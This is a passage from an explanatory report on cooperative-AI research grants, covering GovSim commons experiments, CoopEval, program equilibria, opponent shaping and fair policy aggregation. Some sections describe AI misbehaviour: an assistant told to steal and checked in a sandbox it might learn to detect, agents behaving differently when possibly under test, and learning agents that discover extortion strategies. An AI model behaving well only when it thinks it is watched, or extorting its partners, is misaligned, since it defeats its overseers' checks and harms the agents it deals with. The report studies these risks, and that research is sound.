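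A reminder based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" also helped. The researchers told each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and survival rose by four months on average. However, the stated amount was the sustainable limit, which many agents got wrong when they calculated it themselves, so the experiment can't separate the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of being given the limit.

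*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a stricter version of the fishery. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings could not cover this. With a full lake, 72.5% of the groups kept the fishery going for 12 rounds with at least one member left, and 52.5% did so without anyone starving. The 72.5% figure is more comparable to the 2024 survival rates and suggests progress, but the rules differ and the 2024 rates include two harder scenarios.

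Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The rate of survival without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, where the lake could no longer feed all five agents, only one of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation. Letting the agents reason at length raised that to 11, and so did giving the group a reserve at the start.

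*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could not communicate. When they tried to predict each other, they tended to reason identically and get in each other's way. Their total gain in GovSim rose from 207 to 400 when they instead worked out a division of labour from the shared situation and their assigned roles. Communication may therefore be less essential to cooperation than the 2024 results suggested, at least among agents that reason alike.

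Better reasoning doesn't guarantee that a group of agents will last longer either. In 2024, the models that most often chose a sustainable catch when tested alone also tended to survive longest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) found a weaker connection in a shared-resource game where some agents had power over others. It tested eleven models, including GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini. Some models, such as o4-mini, were almost perfect on several reasoning tests, but their groups still collapsed sooner than those of the best models.

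### Negotiation and measures based on outcomes

The largest of the seven grants went to Jaques and Levine for work on negotiation in language models. They planned a benchmark that would use conversations between models and people to test negotiation, deception, moral reasoning and the ability to model others. One reason was that understanding these abilities could help people guard against models that deceive or coerce. The Cooperative AI Foundation's summary, last updated in December 2024, describes the benchmark as future work and gives no scores. Jaques is also an author of the Concordia paper, but its acknowledgements mention only the Foundation's sponsorship of the contest, so its results can't be credited to this grant.

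Chakraborty and Wellman are developing standard ways to measure cooperation by its outcomes, so an agent that cares about its partner but misses a deal that would benefit both should score lower than one that finds the deal. The metrics are meant to work for language models and for agents trained by reinforcement learning, including in settings that involve people. The Foundation's December 2024 list shows no outputs from the project, which was then in its first year.

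Tewolde, who holds one of the Foundation's PhD fellowships, describes CoopEval in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026). CoopEval compares ways to make cooperation rewarding. Six language models played five games under different rules and made more than 50,000 decisions. A score of 0 matches the result when everyone defects, and 1 matches the result when everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, an average of 2 points per player would score 0.5.

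With no added rules, the models averaged 0.072, close to universal defection. Showing each player its partner's recent record raised the average to 0.321, and repeated play with the same partner raised it to 0.587. A mediator that could act for the players raised it to 0.695. Contracts, under which players paid each other based on their actions, produced the highest average, 0.801.

Averages can also hide exploitation. If one player in the dilemma defects while the other cooperates, the defector receives 5 points and the cooperator 0. Their average of 2.5 would score 0.75. An outcome-based measure therefore needs a check on how the gains are divided, such as GovSim's separate score for equality.

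### Adaptation, spite and coercion

The other three projects concern narrower skills and tendencies. In its July 2025 announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists no outputs for them but warns that recent outputs may be missing.

Vinitsky's project aims to help an agent learn the habits of a new team from only a few interactions. The agent draws on a varied set of strategies and favours those with a short description, on the theory that simple strategies are easier to learn and coordinate around. Vinitsky plans to test whether the agent can form stable coalitions with unknown partners, without becoming easy to exploit, in Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy.

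In a project on spite, Taylor examines whether a model whose training data contains many examples of spiteful behaviour is more likely to adopt spite as a goal during later reinforcement learning. If so, developers could reduce the risk by changing the data before that stage.

Hatz is looking for practical ways to measure how well an AI system can coerce others and to model how the risk grows with that ability. The skill of making credible commitments can be used for both threats and promises, so a test of credibility alone would not show which to expect.

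### How far the results apply to deployed agents

An agent's behaviour in these tests can depend heavily on how the researchers present a choice. When Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from the group, one sentence of framing could move approval from 2.5% to 91%. In another experiment, a law that removed a member passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% when the removal would happen later. Companies write their own instructions for the agents they deploy, so a result from one prompt is a poor guide to how the same model will act under another.

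Deployed agents will also meet partners with different aims. In the basic GovSim test, all five agents run on the same model and receive the same instructions. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit to an established group of four GPT-4o agents. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less, but a company could instruct its agent to ignore such appeals.

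The newer GovSim-style studies that list their models don't include the strongest systems of late 2026 either. Even with those systems, a 12-round game would provide little evidence about how agents behave when they trade for months with real money and tools. This is one reason the 2026 joint call put realistic testbeds first.

The tests are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how a given model will behave. Tewolde simulated a market in which owners copy whichever agents earn the most. With no added rules, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021, because owners stopped using the only model that sometimes cooperated. With contracts, the average score rose from 0.801 to 0.999. The operator of a real marketplace could compare its own rules this way before opening to outside agents, and include some agents built to cheat.

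## Funded projects on theory, learning and human groups

The other ten published grants come to about $2.2 million at the same exchange rates. The two earliest helped set up laboratories, and the rest paid for single projects.

| Lead researchers | Institution | Grant | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon University | $500,000 | 2021–2025 |
| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt | University of Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–2023 |
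| Akbir Khan | University College London | £10,000 | 2023 |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell University | $123,682 | 2023–2025 |
| Wolfram Barfuss | University of Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–2025 |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes | Harvard University | $140,000 | 2024 |
| Ariel Procaccia | Harvard University | $233,264 | 2024–2025 |
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford University | $500,000 | 2024–2025 |
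| Finale Doshi-Velez | Harvard University | $213,707 | 2024–2027 |
| Institute staff | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | 373,000 kronor | 2025 |

### Agents that others can copy or inspect

Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which develops game theory for AI agents. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) argue that giving each agent good goals is not enough. In their example, two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The quality of the whole service is the lower of the two choices. Each agent's score is that quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if the choices are equal. If both choose 7, both score 9. Either agent can get 10 by dropping to 6, which gives the other a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only stable outcome is for both to choose 0 and score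 2.

Software differs from people in ways that might prevent such a collapse. One is that an agent may meet a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an agent that is certain its partner will make the same choice can expect 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If it expects a match with probability *p*, it averages 3*p* points by cooperating and 5 − 4*p* by defecting, so cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7 (about 71%). Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because the agent's choice is evidence of what its partner will do. It fails under causal decision theory, because the choice has no effect on the partner, and defecting gains one or two points whatever the partner does.

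Agents may also be able to read each other's code. Suppose two owners each submit a program that reads the other program and then plays the dilemma once. If both programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, neither owner can gain by switching to another program. However, agents from different companies will rarely have identical code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, including Conitzer and Foerster, studied agents that are similar but not identical.

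Oesterheld had earlier proposed a program that cooperates 1% of the time without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Two such programs start a chain of simulations within simulations, but the 1% chance ends the chain after about 100 levels on average, and each level then copies the cooperative move from the level below. A program that always defects averages 1.04 points against it, compared with 3 for one that cooperates. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, extended the idea to a much wider range of stable outcomes. They also proved that, without a shared source of random numbers, simulation cannot achieve every outcome that is possible with full access to the code.

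Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, asked when it is worth paying to simulate another agent. In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant made by a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000, but if Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice therefore keeps her money, and neither of them gains anything.

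Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and see what it will do. In the cooperative equilibrium, she checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts it, and Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. Neither can do better by changing strategy. Cheating works only when Alice doesn't check, so it earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, which is what it earns by being honest. If Alice never checked, she would lose her $100,000 in 7% of cases, an average loss of $7,000, which is the price of the check. If that price fell to $1,000, Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time, but Alice would check as often as before.

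A second equilibrium remains in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away without checking. In some other games, simulation leaves both sides worse off. For example, two partners could each earn 100 from a business whose profits are kept in an account that one of them protects with a password. If the other can simulate the first partner choosing the password, and so steal the money, the first will refuse to start the business. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulation is accurate, that the code Alice sees is the code Bobble uses, and that the assistant can't tell a sandbox from reality. They warn that the last assumption may become harder to satisfy as agents grow more capable.

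An agent that might be in a simulation has to estimate how likely that is, and there is no agreed method. Suppose half of all households run one copy of an AI system and the other half run two. A copy could put the chance that it is alone in its household at 1/2, because half of the households run only one copy, or at 1/3, because a third of the copies are alone. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, either answer leads to roughly the right decisions if the agent uses evidential decision theory with 1/2 or causal decision theory with 1/3. A designer who mixed up these pairings could build an agent that misjudges the risks of misbehaving when it might be under test.

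The FOCAL paper that sets out the agenda and the one that gives the Alice example both acknowledge support from the Foundation and Polaris Ventures. The second also acknowledges a fund belonging to Jaan Tallinn, so the Foundation can claim only part of the credit.

### Opponent shaping

FOCAL's examples mostly concern agents whose strategies are fixed before play begins. Foerster's group at Oxford studies agents that keep learning and can therefore influence what others learn. The Foundation's grant paid for the group's first postdoctoral researcher, Schroeder de Witt. He and three others wrote the group's paper on a new method of opponent shaping, *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), so the grant very probably supported that work.

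In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. An ordinary learner plays a series of rounds, adjusts its probabilities towards whatever earned more points, and plays again. It ignores how its partner is learning. Two such learners often end up defecting.

An opponent shaper treats each series as one move in a larger game. It uses both players' current strategies to choose its own for the next series, and tries to earn the most points over many series. It will therefore accept a loss now if its partner learns something useful as a result. For example, the shaper can lose points in one series by punishing a defection but make its partner more cooperative in the next.

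An earlier method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), calculated how the partner's learning would respond. Lu and colleagues point out that LOLA looked only a few steps ahead, assumed the partner was an ordinary learner, and required access to the partner's learning algorithm. Their method, M-FOS, learns by trial and error how the partner's learning responds.

Lu and colleagues found that two M-FOS agents reached the best joint outcome when they learned against each other. Against ordinary learners, M-FOS came close to the greatest possible exploitation. It also discovered a known type of extortion strategy. One such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated in the previous round, 1/2 if only the partner defected, 7/26 if only the extortionist defected, and 0 if both defected. Over a long series, a partner that always defects ends up with 1 point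 a round, and one that always cooperates averages about 1.91. The partner therefore learns to cooperate, but the extortionist then averages about 3.73, so its gain above 1 point is three times its partner's.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's October 2022 blog post *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* acknowledges that shaping can produce either cooperation or extortion. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) meets one of the preferences in the Foundation's 2025 call, high social welfare if everyone adopts the method. It does badly on another because it exploits agents that don't adopt it.

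Khan's project tested existing shaping methods on new learners and environments and extended them to more complex games. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, related but independent work produced versions of Melting Pot scenarios that need less computing power. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) is probably connected to the grant because it covers the same subject, but this doesn't prove that the grant paid for it.

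*Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes Advantage Alignment, a later shaping method that is easier to use than LOLA because it avoids complicated calculations and needs little computing power.

### Cooperation that nobody designed

Barfuss studies when agents learn to cooperate even though nobody programmed them to. The Foundation lists *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, as an output of his grant. The paper proposes combining multi-agent reinforcement learning with complexity science, which uses simpler models to explain how group behaviour arises. It is mainly a research agenda, but it includes a worked example. Lewis Hammond, who works for the Foundation, is one of the 14 authors.

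Two agents share an environment that can be prosperous or degraded. Defecting earns an agent more immediately, but each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 points a round until the environment recovers. The chance of recovery is 1% a round, so a collapse lasts 100 rounds on average. The agents' learning follows equations that average out the randomness of trial and error.

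The outcome depended on the discount factor, which is how much a point in the next round counts compared with a point now. Below 0.7, the agents always ended up defecting, and above 0.85 they always ended up cooperating. At 0.7, a point ten rounds away counts for about 3% of a point now, and at 0.85 for about 20%. Between these values, the outcome depended on the agents' starting strategies. The agents didn't need punishment or reciprocity to cooperate, because the loss from a collapse was enough of an incentive.

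The agents' behavior also depended on their history. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor during learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, cooperation lasted until 0.7. A temporary incentive might therefore have a lasting effect. In two cases with nearly identical starting points close to the threshold, learning seemed to have finished after about 180 steps. Little changed for more than 200 more steps, but then the two cases went in opposite directions, which an experiment that stopped at step 300 would have missed.

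The example has only two agents, but the project is about large groups. It also leaves out randomness, which can change the result. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) had already found in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* that random variation in learning can make agents more cooperative.

### Combining the wishes of several people

Procaccia's project concerns AI systems that serve several people with different wishes. The system needs a single policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 8 and 1, and another gives them 4 and 4. The first policy ranks higher if the utilities are added, 9 to 8, but the second ranks higher if they are multiplied, 16 to 8.

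However, utility scales have no natural unit. If we multiply the second person's utilities by ten, the sums become 18 and 44, so the sum now favours the second policy. The products become 80 and 160 and still favour the second. But if we add 10 to the second person's original utilities, the products become 88 and 56, so the product now favours the first policy.

This matters when software infers what people want from what they do, because the same behaviour fits all of these scales. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) therefore use only each person's ranking of the policies, which stays the same whichever scale is used. According to the Foundation's grant summary, the work would cover both voting and the product, but the paper uses the product only to compare results. The paper acknowledges partial support from the Foundation.

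Because there are far too many policies to rank one by one, Alamdari and colleagues represent each policy as a point in a geometric shape, placed according to how often the policy leads to each combination of situation and action. A person's score for a policy is the share of the shape's volume containing policies that the person likes less. One rule, based on the Borda count used in elections, chooses the policy with the highest total score. Another, the max-quantile rule, chooses the policy whose lowest score is as high as possible.

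They proved that there is always a policy that everyone scores at least 1/*e* (about 37%), however many people there are and however much they disagree. In the hardest case, there is only one situation and each person wants a different action. The highest score that a policy can get from everyone is then 50% with two people, 44% with three and 39% with ten.

They also simulated an inspector who could visit only one of five warehouses at a time. The people the inspector served cared about different warehouses and measured losses on different scales. In the results below, a lower Gini index means a more equal outcome, and a higher product score is better.

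| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Product score, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Product score, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Worst-off person first | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The max-quantile rule gave the most equal results, but the Borda count had a higher product score with ten people. The comparison put the sum at a disadvantage because it used the raw scales. A fairer version would rescale each person's scores so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1 before adding them. Changing someone's raw scale would not affect that rule either, but the experiment did not include it.

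The volume-based scores also depend on how a programmer lists the actions. Suppose one person wants a robot to clean the kitchen and another wants it to clean the bathroom. With one action for each room, the max-quantile rule divides the robot's time equally. If the programmer lists two equivalent ways of cleaning the kitchen, the kitchen's share rises to about 71%. With the extra action, most possible policies favour the kitchen, so the second person prefers a policy with even a modest share of bathroom cleaning to most of the others.

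Some of the voting rules are very hard to compute in the worst case. In the experiment, with 243 situations and up to ten people, each rule took less than ten minutes after up to two hours of preparation. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, situations or actions will require better algorithms. They also suspect that people could sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences, but think this would be difficult when software infers preferences from behaviour, because people would have to act out the false ones convincingly.

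### Intentions, commitments and help

Three other projects deal with how agents understand and influence each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's summaries of them, last updated in December 2024, describe plans rather than findings.

Halpern's project is meant to define intention, including collective intention. Two robots that each plan to lift one end of a sofa don't have a collective intention unless each also expects the other to lift. Halpern also plans to study how agents can signal their intentions and how others can reward or punish them based on how reliable those signals are.

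Gerstgrasser and Parkes study situations where a leader commits to a strategy and the others then respond. The leader could be an agent or the designer of the interaction, such as a marketplace that publishes its fees before anyone trades. They planned to develop new ways for a leader to learn which commitment leads the others to cooperate. The leader's aims matter because committing first also gives it power. In one game from Kovařík and colleagues, a player who can't commit gets 1 point and the other gets 2. If that player can commit first, they get 2 points and the other gets 1.

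Gerstenberg and Sadigh's project is about how people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another. If one agent moves a box and another then reaches its goal, an observer can imagine what would have happened if the box had stayed put. The researchers hypothesized that people consider both the action's causal role and what it reveals about the agent's intentions. They planned to build computer models of these judgements and compare them with human participants' answers. Such a model could help with a problem from the Melting Pot contest, where the scores did not show whether an agent had helped or harmed strangers.

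### Negotiators and diplomats

Doshi-Velez's project is developing AI to support negotiators in humanitarian crises. An aid convoy might need permission from an army, a militia and a local council, each of which will agree only if the others do. Standard coalition models identify the best final group. The Cooperative AI Foundation says this project will also cover how coalitions form over several rounds and how to put humanitarian goals first. The researchers will use reinforcement learning to develop strategies and language models to extract information from case files. They plan to test the system on invented scenarios with members of the public, and then with teams of frontline negotiators.

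SIPRI used its grant for a scoping study of the risks that interacting AI agents may pose to international peace and security. SIPRI aimed to make diplomats more aware of these risks and to prepare for a possible larger project on how international bodies should govern them.

### From small games to advanced systems

Most of the theory in these projects comes from games with a few players and known payoffs, but advanced agents will often interact in large groups where payoffs are unknown. Grantees Conitzer and Oesterheld give further reasons for caution. They cite a simulation of repeated play on social networks in which a gradual change in conditions made cooperation drop suddenly from full to none. They also report that standard learning algorithms settle on mutual defection in games where programs can read each other, even though cooperation would also be stable.

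Conitzer is optimistic mainly because software of any size is easy to copy and inspect. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*, he argues that designers can make AI agents fundamentally unlike human ones, which opens up new ways to avoid bad outcomes. He admits that this difference also makes many of researchers' intuitions about games and decisions less reliable. A practical advantage of simulation is that Alice can run a large neural network and see what it does without understanding it. But she needs Bobble's permission, and a company with trade secrets may refuse.

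Barfuss and colleagues argue that tipping points and similar effects are "highly likely" in large systems because they already appear in very simple ones. That is a good reason to look for them, but it is little help in predicting where they will occur. The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.85 come from one example, and adding agents or randomness could change them.

Findings about risks generalize more easily than findings about benefits. The quality game is a single counterexample, but that is enough to disprove the idea that nearly aligned agents always produce good outcomes. The claim that simulation will help Alice and Bobble depends on all the assumptions listed earlier.

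The best evidence that the theory applies to modern AI comes from Tewolde's CoopEval study, in which contracts and mediators greatly increased cooperation among language models. However, the study tested these new players in the same kind of small game. Tewolde belongs to FOCAL, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025).
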